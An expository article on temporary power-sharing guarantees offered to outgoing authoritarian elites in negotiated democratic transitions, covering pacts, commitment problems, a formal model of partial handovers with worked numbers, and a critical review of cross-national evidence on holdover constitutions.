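# Temporary power-sharing guarantees to outgoing elites in negotiated transitions

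## What outgoing rulers are promised

A temporary power-sharing guarantee is a promise to authoritarian rulers that they will keep some part in government, usually for a set number of years, if they give up control peacefully. Oppositions and foreign governments have also promised rulers seats in parliament, laws protecting them from prosecution and a safe place to live abroad, among other things, to persuade them to leave office. Such bargains shaped the end of military rule in Uruguay and Chile, of the Franco regime in Spain and of apartheid in South Africa.

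The rulers in these cases could have fought on, at least for a while, and before leaving they wanted to know what would happen to them. Their opponents wanted them gone without a war. In *Transitions to democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (1991) warned that on the way to democracy, people with arms may kill the opposition and people who control productive resources may starve it. Promises are a way to get both groups to hold off.

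Outgoing rulers have to give up the means of enforcing a promise before it falls due. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The rulers don't believe the promise because everyone can see in advance that keeping it will be against the promiser's interest. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo (2014) use this to explain why Muammar Gaddafi turned down offers of asylum in 2011 and fought. Libyans killed him that year, in a war with some 30,000 casualties. Albertus and Menaldo think his refusal was rational, though it looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight, because an opposition has a strong incentive to promise safety beforehand and punish afterwards. Democracy also brings in politicians who took no part in the deal and have even less reason to honour it.

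The *outgoing elite* consists of the leaders, officers, officials and allied owners who stand to lose power in the transition. A *guarantee* is a promise that the other side makes to this elite about its office, safety or property to win its consent. *Power-sharing* gives a losing or minority side a part in government that votes alone would not give it. A *sunset clause* ends an arrangement on a date that the parties fix when they make it. An *amnesty* is a law that bars prosecution or punishment for a class of past acts. A *holdover constitution* is one that the old regime wrote and that still governs the country after democratization.

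### Five kinds of promise

The promises sort into five kinds, though most settlements mix them.

- A share of office. The National Party, which had run apartheid, kept a place in South Africa's government after the African National Congress (ANC) won the 1994 election.
- Reserved seats and vetoes. Chile returned to elected government in 1990 under General Augusto Pinochet's constitution, which gave members of the old elite seats in the senate without election.
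- Protection of jobs and property. South Africa's settlement also stopped the new government from replacing the soldiers, police officers and civil servants of the old state.
- Immunity. Brazil's generals made it a condition of leaving that nobody would prosecute them, and civilian politicians, as Huntington (1991) reports in *How Countries Democratize*, had little choice but to agree.
- Exile. Foreign governments invited Bashar al-Assad of Syria to take asylum during the uprising against him, and he chose a crackdown instead.

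These guarantees protect different people. A cabinet post is worth a lot to a party leader but very little to a police captain facing a torture case. Job protection can reassure a hundred thousand clerks and constables while leaving the president unprotected. Exile may save one family and do nothing for the officers who stay behind. An opposition that wants the whole elite to leave quietly therefore probably has to find out which members could still wreck the transition and what they fear.

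Outgoing rulers sometimes act without waiting for a promise. After the Sandinistas lost Nicaragua's election in February 1990, they apparently transferred a large amount of government property to their supporters. A businessman hostile to them told reporters that they were selling houses and vehicles to themselves. Before leaving power, Pinochet's government transferred property and records from other state agencies to the armed forces. Huntington links the Nicaraguan case to a problem peculiar to one-party states, where party and state have merged and it is unclear which owns the buildings and bank accounts.

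### Pacts and dictated rules

Some guarantees come out of negotiation and others out of a drafting committee that the old regime controlled.

The standard account of negotiated transitions is in Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986). They define a pact as an explicit, though not always public, agreement among a select set of actors that sets rules for exercising power, based on mutual guarantees for the parties' "vital interests". At its core, each side agrees not to use some of its capacity to harm the other. The parties typically renounce violence, promise not to call in outsiders (the army or the crowd), and often agree to settle later disputes through another pact. Pacts tend to form when the two sides need each other and neither can impose what it wants.

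When one side is much stronger, there may be nothing to negotiate. Rulers in total disgrace have no bargaining power, while those with enough cohesion and resources can write the rules themselves. Their opponents must then compete on those terms or risk having no part in what follows.

Of the 35 countries that democratized or at least liberalized between 1974 and 1990, Samuel Huntington classed 16 as "transformations", in which the people in power took the lead, 11 as "transplacements", in which government and opposition acted jointly, and 6 as "replacements", in which the opposition led and the regime collapsed or fell to its opponents. Foreign intervention accounted for the other 2. Military rulers almost always asked for two things, which Huntington calls exit guarantees: no prosecution or other retaliation for what officers had done in power, and a continued institutional role and autonomy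 for the armed forces, often including their arms factories and other businesses. What they got depended on their strength. In Brazil and Peru the military dominated the process and civilians acquiesced. In Uruguay, where power was more even, negotiation reduced the demands. The Greek and Argentine juntas, which had just suffered military defeats, made the same requests, and civilian leaders rejected them outright.

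The officers who obtained the firmest promises were the ones who could most easily have stayed in power or returned to it, so they needed a promise least at the time. A guarantee that only reflects the balance of force at signing will protect them less once that balance shifts against them.

Outgoing regimes write rules alone partly to get around this problem. According to Albertus and Menaldo, the ruling party or the army typically organizes and controls the assembly that drafts the constitution, excludes its most radical opponents, and then holds a referendum on the text. The opposition can protest or strike for better terms, as it did in Peru in 1979, but it generally goes along because it considers an unfair role in the process better than none. Their later book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, lists the constitutional tools that outgoing regimes use, including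 the design of the electoral system, appointed legislators, federalism and legal immunities.

The line between the two sorts is blurry in practice. In the introduction to *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo put South Africa among the democracies that elites designed before they left, and say that the apartheid government largely controlled the process. The National Party could block any text it found unacceptable, but the ANC took part in the negotiations and agreed to share the cabinet for only five years. Chile's opposition inherited a constitution that Pinochet's government had produced, with senators appointed for life. Both arrangements protected an old elite, but grouping them together hides whether the people bound by the guarantee had any say in when it would end, which is the difference that matters most for removing it later.

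### Where the idea came from

The study of such bargains began with a practical purpose, at a series of meetings that the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington held between 1979 and 1981 on how the dictatorships of southern Europe and Latin America might end. O'Donnell and Schmitter's book set out the lessons. They had "virtually no existing literature to draw upon", as Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*. Przeworski, another participant, gave his own account in *Democratization Revisited*, a talk that the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, has put online. The leading theories of the day traced democracy to economic development or to the agrarian class structure of centuries past. The forty or so scholars at the meetings ignored these theories because they wanted to know what an opposition could do besides wait. They came to favor the phrase *ruptura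 pactada*, a negotiated break with the old regime. Most of them were socialists of one kind or another, and many found it painful to accept that such a break might require leaving property and privilege alone, but Przeworski says they accepted it because they cared first about stopping the killing.

O'Donnell and Schmitter did not pretend that the price was low. Pacts, they wrote, move a country toward democracy "by undemocratic means": a few established groups settle matters among themselves, limit competition, keep awkward subjects off the agenda and distort the equality of citizens. They still thought pacts desirable wherever they were possible, and they described three:

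- In a military pact, a leader within the regime restores basic rights and tolerates some open criticism. In exchange, moderate opponents refrain from disruption, don't press too soon to govern, and don't seek sanctions against officers for past "excesses".
- In a political pact, party leaders restrict the range of policy, divide offices and benefits proportionately, and keep other parties out. They agree in return not to appeal to the army or mobilize the masses.
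- In an economic pact, owners get assurance that their property is safe for the foreseeable future, and workers that their claims will eventually be met. O'Donnell and Schmitter expected this to be the hardest to make effective, since neither unions nor business associations could be sure of delivering their own members.

They also guessed, apparently correctly, which pacts would last. They expected a military pact to give way soon, as newly tolerated groups pushed for more. But they thought a pact among parties could outlast the danger that had produced it, because the politicians in it would have guaranteed jobs that they wanted to keep.

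Later events have given less support to their argument that pacts are better than no pacts. They noted that Venezuela and Colombia had pacted and survived, while every unpacted democracy in Latin America except Costa Rica had at some time reverted to authoritarian rule, and they were pessimistic about new unpacted democracies such as Argentina's. Argentina has held competitive elections ever since, while Venezuela is on Albertus and Menaldo's list of countries sliding back into authoritarianism. The comparison was always weak evidence because it rested on only two or three cases on each side.

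Przeworski stated the puzzle more precisely with a model in which fully informed players never reach democracy. A dictator can keep the system closed or open it a little. If he opens it, the opposition can either join on his terms, which produces a broader dictatorship, or mobilize for full democracy, in which case he must repress it or give in. The dictator likes the broader dictatorship best and democracy least, while the opposition likes democracy best and the status quo least. If repression would work, the opposition foresees this and settles for the broader dictatorship. If repression would fail, the dictator foresees that the opposition will mobilize, so he never opens the system.

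Yet countries do make the transition. In the SSRC talk, Przeworski attributes this largely to misjudgment by dictators, who think they can reverse the opening and will win the vote. A reformist friend assured him in June 1989 that Poland's communists would take more than half of the hundred seats in the freely contested senate, and they took none. But he also says that a compromise becomes possible when the rulers' payoffs change so that a negotiated exit with guarantees is better for them than the risk of overthrow. In the game, a guarantee makes democracy less bad for the dictator. If it makes democracy better for him than the status quo, and he believes the promise, he can open the system without misjudging where it will lead.

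In *The Third Wave* (1991), Huntington devoted a section to the moral question of whether to prosecute and punish or forgive and forget, which he called the torturer problem. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found strong evidence that democracy is more likely in richer countries and that regimes change more often in economic downturns, but little support for most of the field's other arguments. According to Albertus and Menaldo, Geddes argues that pacts explain few transitions because nobody can enforce them once democracy arrives. They try to answer that objection with a study of dictators who left office between 1875 and 2004, and find that those who left behind a holdover constitution were less likely to suffer severe punishment.

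### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Geddes's objection concerns only how a guarantee is enforced. What the guarantee protects, how long it lasts, and how it ends matter about as much.

A guarantee may protect a person or a source of *rents*, the income and policy benefits that come from controlling offices, resources or firms. Immunity for a retired general denies his victims a hearing in court, but it ends when he dies. A veto over land reform doesn't end with its original holders, so their heirs and successors can keep using it.

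O'Donnell and Schmitter note that a pact may run for a set period or only for as long as the parties consent. The parties often see it as temporary at first, but parts of it end up in statutes and constitutions. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, accept that a pact may impose some nondemocratic limits for a short period around the first free election. They also warn that a pact with nothing undemocratic in it at the start may shut new groups out of politics if the parties keep it too long.

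The crudest way to enforce a guarantee is for the army to threaten to retake power. That threat fades, so elites try to replace it with law while they still can. Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a constitution might then hold by itself. Its opponents may never assemble a coalition large enough to change it. It gives officers and other members of the old elite a common set of terms to defend. A government that ignores one inconvenient provision weakens the authority of its other laws, and the elite can use the advantages the constitution gives it to gain more. These arguments are reasonable, but the second still depends on the army, because common terms help only if the officers are still willing and able to defend them.

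A guarantee can expire on schedule, the parties can renegotiate it, or a later majority can repeal or break it. J. Samuel Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, explains why ending one would be hard. Borrowing from O'Donnell, he distinguishes two transitions, one to an elected government and another to a working democratic regime. The arrangements that reassure the old rulers during the first, such as unelected legislators, an army outside executive control or a council that can review government decisions, are often the ones that have to go during the second. Later writers call such institutions *authoritarian enclaves*. Removing them can be risky, and elected governments may prefer to leave them alone. Valenzuela points out that elected governments can succeed one another for years without a coup simply because each avoids challenging the people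 whose power lies beyond the voters' reach.

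## Judging whether a promise will be believed

A ruler who is offered a guarantee has to guess what his opponents will want once they have replaced him, however sincere they are when they offer it. If he expects them to break the guarantee, he will hold on to power even when a deal would have left both sides better off.

The best-known theory of democratization addresses the opposite problem, in which the poor doubt the promises of a rich elite. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) describe a society where the poor have too much to lose from an uprising in most years, but less to lose in a recession. The elite would like to prevent a revolt by promising to share its wealth, but the poor know that the threat of revolt will pass and that the elite will then stop sharing. So the elite gives them the vote, which lets a poor majority set taxes from then on.

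The new majority then has a similar problem. It would like to promise low taxes so that the rich don't stage a coup in the next recession, but nobody expects it to keep taxes down in good years, when the rich would lose too much from a coup to threaten one. An irreversible cap on taxes would leave even the poor better off, because it would prevent coups that destroy output. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that countries can amend their constitutions, so the cap's value depends on how long people expect it to last.

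The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining that year's economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, wrote that neither a ruler's promise of reform nor a reformer's promise to compensate him after he goes is credible. In the Academy's simple model, when rulers can seize whatever people earn in the open, people move into less productive work that is easier to hide. If the two sides could sign a binding contract, the income lost this way could pay off the rulers and leave everyone else richer too.

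Fearon and Francois (2026) argue in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* that the critical obstacle is the credibility of the opposition's promise. Acemoglu and Robinson assume one tax rate for everybody, which stops the majority from singling out the old elite. Without that restriction, an elected government can tax the old rulers separately, take their firms or put them on trial, and it will leave them just enough that a coup isn't worth attempting. Rulers who foresee this would rather repress the uprising. Fearon and Francois also assume that leaving office permanently weakens the old elite, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model its opportunities for a coup come and go with the economy.

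### What might hold the winners to it

Geddes argues that usually nothing enforces a promise to outgoing rulers once they have left office. An army can enforce an amnesty only if it can still threaten violence, and that depends on its condition at the time, not on any earlier agreement. South Korea's military had seemed one of the most successful, yet the country later punished its former military rulers more severely than most countries whose rulers had left in weakness. Albertus and Menaldo liken this view to Fearon's 1998 argument about minorities. He argued that a group that expects to grow weaker does better to fight now than to accept a constitution that cannot protect it later.

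Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, agrees that no court will enforce a political pact but is more hopeful about pacts with the military. A ruler who expects punishment won't leave, and asylum may not reassure him, since the host country may withdraw protection for its own reasons. But an army still has its weapons after the handover, and civilians keep the deal because they know the army can return if they break it.

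Fearon and Francois object that this works only because Sutter assumes a government must either keep or break the whole deal. Real governments can break it one clause at a time. Myanmar's constitution, which the generals had written, barred Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency, so after her party won the 2015 election it created a post above the president and gave it to her. The generals were angry but did not stage a coup over it. A government that breaks a deal gradually can reduce what the army gets from it to the army's *coup value*, which is what the old elite can expect to gain from trying to retake power by force. At that point the army is barely willing to refrain from a coup.

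Albertus and Menaldo put more trust in the constitution. Their book describes how elites can use the legal advantages it gives them to gain practical ones. Outgoing dictators can fill the courts with loyal judges, who then strike down laws that would allow prosecutions. Their wealthy allies finance parties and newspapers and push for policies that widen inequality, which leaves them with more money to spend on politics.

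Fearon and Francois ask what stops a newly elected leader from declaring such a constitution void because a dictatorship imposed it, and then drafting another. Fear of a coup is only a partial deterrent, because the government can always make its changes just small enough to avoid one. They argue that the old elite must also keep direct control of some rents. In Myanmar, the army staffed the local administration and controlled the jade-mining areas, and officers' families ran conglomerates that foreign investors needed as partners. Parliament could pass a law about jade, but its side would have had to start a fight to collect the money.

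These two positions differ less than they seem to, because a judge whom the dictator appointed is also a kind of direct control until someone removes him. But a government can retire a judge by statute, whereas it would need soldiers to take a mine that other soldiers hold. A ruler judging an offer should probably ask how the other side would, in practice, take back each item in it.

### Why the army refuses a full handover

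Fearon and Francois model this as a game between an army, which represents the old elite, and an opposition. Each period, the state produces one unit of rents. At the start, the army chooses whether to keep power or hand it over. The outcome depends on five quantities, and the values below are only illustrative.

- δ = 0.9 is the worth today of a unit of rents next period.
- S = 0.8 is the chance that a dictatorship survives a period. Otherwise a revolution finishes the army as a political force.
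- β = 0.6 is what a revolution leaves of each later period's rents.
- p = 0.7 measures how much of its strength the army keeps after leaving office. A coup succeeds with probability pS, here 0.56.
- ρ = 0.9 is the chance that the coup threat lasts another period. Otherwise democracy reaches *consolidation*, the point at which the old elite can no longer retake power by force.

If the army stays in power, it survives each period with probability S. When it survives, it takes the whole unit and faces the same prospect again, so its expected value is Vᴹ = S(1 + δVᴹ) = S/(1 − δS) = 0.8/0.28, or 2.86. The opposition gets something only after a revolution, and its expected value is Vᴼ = (1 − S)β/[(1 − δ)(1 − δS)], or 4.29. A state at peace would produce Π = 1/(1 − δ) = 10 in all, so dictatorship wastes nearly 3 of the 10.

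Suppose the army hands over everything. In each period the opposition offers it a share of the rents, and the army either accepts or attempts a coup. A successful coup returns it to power, so attempting one is worth pS(1 + δVᴹ), which simplifies to pVᴹ, or 2.00. The opposition has no reason to offer the army more than this value. With these numbers, it needs to offer only 38% of the rents in each period until consolidation, when the payments stop. The army would need about 54% to do as well as it does in power, so it stays in power.

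The army refuses a full handover whenever p is below 1, because pVᴹ is then smaller than Vᴹ. It does so even if leaving office would weaken it only very slightly and it would never weaken further.

This also hurts the opposition. A full handover would be worth 8.00 to it, compared with 4.29 under dictatorship, and it would be willing to give the army 3 in exchange. But it can't credibly promise 3, because the army knows the opposition would later give only 2.

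### When a partial handover works

In the other version of the game, the army proposes to keep direct control of a share α of the rents and lets the opposition govern with the rest. If the opposition refuses, the dictatorship continues. If it accepts, each side decides every period whether to pass some of its rents to the other. Then the army decides whether to stage a coup, and the opposition decides whether to walk out. A walkout leads to the same fight as a coup, with the same odds. The opposition can demand part of the army's share or pass laws about it, but cannot collect any of that share without risking the fight.

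The army therefore has to leave the opposition at least what it could expect from fighting, which is Fᴼ = pSδVᴼ + (1 − pS)Π. The army wins with probability 0.56, in which case the opposition goes back to waiting for a revolution, and loses with probability 0.44, in which case democracy is safe. The opposition's expected payoff is 6.56. The army can keep the remaining 3.44 of the 10, which is more than the 2.86 it gets from dictatorship. Because the arrangement could end in any period, the army needs a share α* = (1 − ρδ)(Π − Fᴼ), or about 65%, to collect that amount. It can expect to hold that share for ten periods, since the chance of consolidation is one in ten each period.

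A deal of this kind requires the army to stay strong enough that the opposition would rather accept the bargain than fight over it, which means p must be at least p* = 1/[(1 − δS)(Π − δVᴼ)], here 0.58. The army must also expect to stay that strong for long enough, which means ρ must be at least ρ* = [S − (1 − δS)]/δS, here 0.72.

| Strength kept (p) | Chance the threat lasts another period (ρ) | Army's share of rents | Worth to the army | Better than dictatorship (2.86)? |
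|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 65% | 3.44 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 96% | 3.44 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% | 2.70 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 47% | 2.46 | No |

At p = 0.5 the opposition's chances in a fight are so good that it won't leave the army enough. At ρ = 0.7 the army would do worse than under dictatorship even if it kept all the rents, because it would probably not keep them for long. In the row between, the army expects to receive rents for only five periods, so it has to take nearly all of them during that time. An opposition that bargains for a shorter guarantee should therefore expect to concede a larger share of the rents in each year of it. It seems a stretch to call a 96% share for the army power-sharing, though the opposition in the model accepts it because democracy follows.

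Some conditions that favor a deal are unexpected. If a revolution would destroy more, the threshold p* falls because the opposition accepts worse terms. A failed deal may bring back the dictatorship and the risk of a ruinous revolution. Greater fear on the army's side plays no part in this model. A higher chance of revolt under the dictatorship lowers both thresholds. Fearon and Francois expect military and single-party regimes to be more willing to try a partial handover than personal dictatorships, which are more likely to collapse when the leader leaves office.

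According to *Understanding Elite-Led Democratization and their Limitations*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of a talk Fearon gave at Stanford, elite-led transitions risk less violence than revolutions but are likely to produce only partial democracy, because the old elite keeps its influence and income. In the model, the army agrees to the partial arrangement knowing that it will eventually end in full democracy unless ρ is exactly 1.

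### Warnings and end dates

The model so far assumes that consolidation comes without warning, so the army can stage a coup in one period and find in the next that it can't. Fearon and Francois then suppose that, with probability σ, both sides see consolidation coming. The sign might be an election result, a split in the old regime or a wave of protest. An army that sees the sign knows that its share will be worth nothing next period, while a coup today is still worth 2.00, so it stages one. They interpret Myanmar's coup of February 2021 this way because it followed a second landslide against the army's party, in which the army lost even some of its own strongholds.

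On the numbers above, the army does worse with a warning than without one. If σ is 0.5, half of these transitions end in a coup attempt, and each successful coup brings back dictatorship and the danger of revolution. This lowers the two sides' combined expected value from 10 to about 9.7. The opposition still needs its 6.56, so the army bears the loss. Its share drops from 65% to 51%, and its expected value from 3.44 to 3.12. If σ is above about 0.87, the army does better by staying in power.

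Fearon and Francois note that a government able to act after the sign appeared could sometimes buy the army off with a single large payment. That wouldn't work in this example, because a coup is worth 2.00 and the state can hand out only 1.00 in any period.

Their model has no sunset clause, but their argument bears on one. A date in the agreement is a highly visible sign, and the danger depends on what the old elite loses that day. If its right to cabinet seats lapses while its army is as strong as before, the new government will still have to concede enough to keep the soldiers in barracks, so they have no special reason to strike just before the date. But if the old elite will lose its means of fighting that day, for example because the government will dismiss its officers, it has a reason to stage a coup first. It therefore seems safer to let offices expire on a fixed date and to reform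 the army gradually, with no announced day on which it becomes harmless.

The end date also creates a commitment problem on the elite's side. An elite that controls a source of rents firmly enough to make the guarantee believable can also refuse to give it up when the guarantee expires. A sunset clause is easier to enforce on a ministry, where the minister's signature is no longer valid after the term ends, than on a mine guarded by soldiers.

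Acemoglu and Robinson found a related danger in land reform. Redistributing land makes democracy safer in the long run, because a more equal society taxes its rich less. But time passes between the law and the transfer, and if a recession lasts through the delay, landowners may back a coup while they still own the land. Some democracies that would have been safe without reform are at risk during this period. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Chile's new rulers removed 43% of the land expropriated by Salvador Allende's government from the reform, partly by returning it to its former owners.

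### Why outside money may not help

Foreign governments often try to influence the decision by offering aid, investment or an end to sanctions. Fearon and Francois model this as an increase in the state's rents from 1 to a larger amount γ for as long as democracy lasts. Under a full handover, the increase makes no difference to the army, because its only alternative to the opposition's offer is still a coup, which would bring the sanctions back. The value of a coup to the army stays at 2.00, and the opposition keeps the entire gain.

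When outside money raises rents, an army that agrees to a partial handover keeps its share of a larger total. The opposition also has more to lose by walking out, so it tolerates terms it would otherwise reject. If the money raises rents by a fifth, the thresholds in the example fall to about 0.48 for p and 0.64 for ρ, and both failed deals in the table become possible. With enough money, even a regime that faced no risk of revolution might agree to leave.

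Fearon and Francois add that the benefits must depend strictly on both sides keeping to the terms. Donors may dislike the rest of the argument, since few of them want to enrich generals. But if donors keep all the benefits from the old elite, those benefits give it no reason to leave power.

### What the model leaves out

Fearon and Francois illustrate their theory with a single country and don't estimate any of the five quantities there. Negotiators could not look them up either. The model assumes both sides know exactly how strong the army will be, so it excludes one of the most common ways for a deal to fail, in which the generals believe they could retake the capital and the opposition believes they couldn't. It also excludes the dictators Przeworski describes, who opened the system because they wrongly expected to win the vote.

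Coups in the model are bloodless. If they did harm, the opposition would be slower to walk out and the army could keep more, so this simplification probably makes power-sharing look harder than it is. The army's strength stays constant and then vanishes all at once, although Fearon and Francois report that they have also worked out cases of gradual decline. More important for anyone drafting an agreement, they consider only a fixed share and unchanging strategies, which excludes a guarantee that shrinks by agreed steps and a government that keeps its word to earn trust for the next bargain. They also set aside rulers who expect to do well in free elections, whom other researchers have found readier to take the risk.

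The model assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they want. That is true of income from jade, but Sutter's all-or-nothing assumption may be closer to the truth for personal safety, because a general is either in prison or not. A government can trim a military budget a little each year without ever giving officers a good enough reason to revolt, but it can't arrest a former president in stages. The threat of a coup may therefore protect immunity better than it protects money, as long as the officers would still act on it.

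Each side in the model also acts as one person. Apolte (2023), in *To Democratize or not to Democratize?*, divides the winning side into separate actors and finds another source of assurance there. The old elite hands power to a government with three branches, which can seize the elite's property only if all three join in. When the branches must choose at the same moment, each hesitates, because a branch that breaks the rules alone ends up with nothing. If a leader can move first and the others can see it, betrayal becomes easier because they no longer have to guess what the leader will do.

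An old elite in this position needs opponents who check one another, not an army in reserve. Apolte thinks this is why elites in Western countries, who had long divided power among themselves, dared to accept democracy while other elites fought it. He adds that a country can hardly create institutions that divide power from nothing, so elites leaving a highly centralized dictatorship are the least likely to have this assurance.

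## What guarantees have bought and cost across countries

If nothing enforces a guarantee after the handover, as Geddes argues, dictators who left with legal protections should have fared no better than those who left without them. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) tested this on 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They recorded whether the last ruler before each transition went into exile, was imprisoned or was killed within a year of leaving office, which happened in 19 cases. They also recorded whether the new democracy began under a constitution held over from the dictatorship.

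Of the 54 rulers who left under a holdover constitution, 5 (about 9%) suffered one of these punishments in the first year, compared with 14 of the other 59 (about 24%). Rulers without a holdover constitution were thus roughly two and a half times as likely to be punished, though three in four of them also avoided these punishments that year. Albertus and Menaldo report the figures as 4% and 12% because they divide by all 113 rulers.

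The raw difference is 15 percentage points, and it rises to 19 when Albertus and Menaldo control for income, growth, population, civil war and the ruler's record in international conflicts. The result also holds when they control for how the ruler took power, how long he held it and which region he governed. Rulers who had built a personal dictatorship did worse than those who led a military or single-party regime. In a separate test with no one-year limit, former dictators lived longer after leaving office if a holdover constitution was in force.

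Albertus and Menaldo also compared democracies after the Second World War to see how outgoing elites were protected. Democracies with holdover constitutions were 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which helps an unpopular old party keep seats in parliament. They were also 15 points more likely to have a right-wing executive and 34 points less likely to let voters directly elect both the local executive and the local council. Their armies were a third larger. In Bulgaria, the former communists held only 44% of the seats and still got the government to drop corruption charges against Andrey Lukanov, their last leader before democracy.

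### Which constitutions count

A constitution counts as a holdover if a dictatorship was in power when it was drafted and adopted, regardless of who wrote it or why. Turkey's 1982 constitution, which the ruling generals imposed before the 1983 election, fits the idea of a guarantee well. Peru's 1979 constitution fits less well, since it was written by an elected assembly chaired by Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, whose party had been the army's enemy for decades. South Korea's 1987 constitution also counts as a holdover, although *Bounded Democratization* (Self 2022) says that civilians wrote it and voters then approved it in a referendum. Mexico's dates from 1917, when the party that lost power there in 2000 did not yet exist, so that party can hardly have written it to protect itself after leaving office.

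Albertus and Menaldo acknowledge in their 2018 book that the line between autocratic and democratic constitutions is hard to draw, and say that their classification leans against their own argument. Their example is Portugal, where officers still ruled while the assembly drafted most of the constitution, which gave a military council the powers of a constitutional court. They count it as democratic because Portugal adopted it in 1976, the year democracy began, and that choice does work against their argument. But by the same rule, they credit the old regimes in Peru and South Korea with protections that opponents helped to write.

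The book also reclassifies nine rulers who suffered punishment, listing them as having left with a holdover constitution, whereas the article lists them as having left without one. They include Alberto Fujimori of Peru, Manuel Noriega of Panama, Yahya Khan of Pakistan and Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. The label can mean little, since Romania's communist constitution formally remained in place for a while after soldiers shot Ceaușescu in 1989.

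The changes affect the result. Both lists cover the 149 people who ruled within a year of a transition. Under the article's classification, roughly one in seven of those with a holdover constitution were punished, compared with one in three of the rest. Using the book's classification with the same record of who was punished, the figures are one in five and one in three. This shrinks the gap by about a third, and these raw counts don't control for any other factors.

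Some of the people on the lists never needed a guarantee. The lists include William Gladstone, as Britain's last leader before democracy, and prime ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, none of whom had reason to fear execution. Michael Collins, whom opponents killed in an ambush during the Irish civil war, counts as a punished dictator. South Africa is missing because Albertus and Menaldo require that power change hands between parties before they call a country democratic, and the ANC had won every election. The statistics therefore exclude the best-known temporary power-sharing deal, even though both the article and the book use it as a leading illustration.

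### Whether the constitution did the protecting

The main sample has only 19 punishments, so a few cases can change the result. Pinochet and South Korea's Chun Doo Hwan count as unpunished because they were arrested years after leaving power. Counting them as punished would raise the punishment rate under holdover constitutions from 9% to 13%, compared with 24% without such constitutions. In groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven, compared with one time in 25 for the original gap. But a fair recount would have to follow everyone in the sample for decades, and it would also add punishments among those who left without holdover constitutions. Uruguay's Gregorio Álvarez, who left without one in 1985, counts as unpunished but went to prison much later.

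A larger worry is that a ruler's strength may explain both his constitutional protections and his later safety. A dictator with a loyal army and a disciplined party can write the constitution, and the same army and party can keep him out of prison whatever its terms. Chun's first year of safety, for example, came under Roh Tae-woo, a retired general from his own party who had won the 1987 election.

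Albertus and Menaldo take this objection seriously and try to answer it with instrumental variables. The method needs something that makes a holdover constitution more likely but has no other bearing on what happens to the dictator. They use two such things:

- The age of the state, as a measure of its capacity. Moving from the lowest to the highest value raises the chance of a holdover constitution by 65 points.
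- Whether the dictatorship had a legislature with real power over the executive. That adds 21 points.

An old state and a legislature are both plausible reasons for a regime to succeed in writing a constitution that lasts, but it is harder to believe that they have no other effect. An old state with established courts and police may treat a fallen ruler differently from a new one, under any constitution. The assumption is even more doubtful for the legislature, because Albertus and Menaldo write that officials of Mexico's old ruling party relied on it to avoid prosecution. They could reply that the legislature's powers came from the constitution, but the party's seats would still be at least part of what protected those officials.

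Albertus and Menaldo defend the instruments by citing powerful dictators who suffered because they lacked a constitution of their own, and weak ones who kept theirs and came to no harm. Their powerful dictators include Carlos Castillo Armas of Guatemala, but their book moves him to the other group. They also report a statistical test that found no sign of conflicting results from the two instruments, though two instruments with the same flaw would also pass.

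The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. The coefficients in the linear models run from about 0.9 to 1.4. Taken literally, they mean that a holdover constitution would cut the chance of punishment by 90 to 140 percentage points, in a sample where fewer than a quarter of rulers were punished. Albertus and Menaldo warn against reading these coefficients as probabilities, and linear models of yes-or-no outcomes do sometimes give impossible values. Still, we would expect estimates this far from the simple 15-point gap if the instruments affected dictators' fates by some other route. The 15-point gap is probably the better guide. It may be too high because strong rulers tend both to get holdover constitutions and to escape punishment, or too low because the classification is noisy, and it's hard to say which error is larger.

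New leaders may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to constitutions. *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism* (Gonzalez-Ocantos 2024), a review of the political scientist Monika Nalepa's work, recounts her explanation for Eastern Europe. The communist secret services had recruited informers inside the opposition. Where they had recruited many, the new leaders had reason to leave their predecessors alone, because a trial might reveal who had collaborated.

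*The Fate of Former Authoritarian Elites Under Democracy* (Albertus 2019) provides better support for the constitutional argument. It follows the upper ranks of outgoing regimes, not just their leaders, across Latin America from 1900 to 2015. Where a holdover constitution lasted through the transition, these elites were less likely to suffer even nominal punishment. They were also more likely to return to power through elections, appointments or seats on the boards of large companies, especially in national posts. Some officials will therefore use a guarantee to regain power, even if the opposition expects them to retire. The study covers one region and relies on instrumental variables for its causal claim, so some of the doubt about strong elites applies here too.

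### The price in redistribution

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that a poor majority will use the vote to tax the rich. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) tested this in *Gaming Democracy* with worldwide data from 1972 to 2008. They found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only where the elite had been politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced a revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution instead of keeping the old elite's. The pattern held across three measures of redistribution.

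Their explanation is that owners of land and firms don't always do well under dictators, because a new ruler may seize their property to reward his followers. If the owners can get a guarantee against redistribution before the first election, democracy may be safer for them than another dictator. The guarantee then wins the consent of people who could otherwise finance a coup, but poorer voters go without schools, clinics and land that they might have had.

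The 2018 book extends the argument to 122 transitions between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy inherited a constitution from a dictatorship, and since 1950 the share has been 70%. Only 26 of those 80 democracies had annulled the inherited constitution by 2006, though others had amended it. Albertus and Menaldo find that democracies with inherited constitutions score poorly on inclusiveness but well on checks on the executive, as one would expect if the people who wrote the rules wanted to limit what the next government could do.

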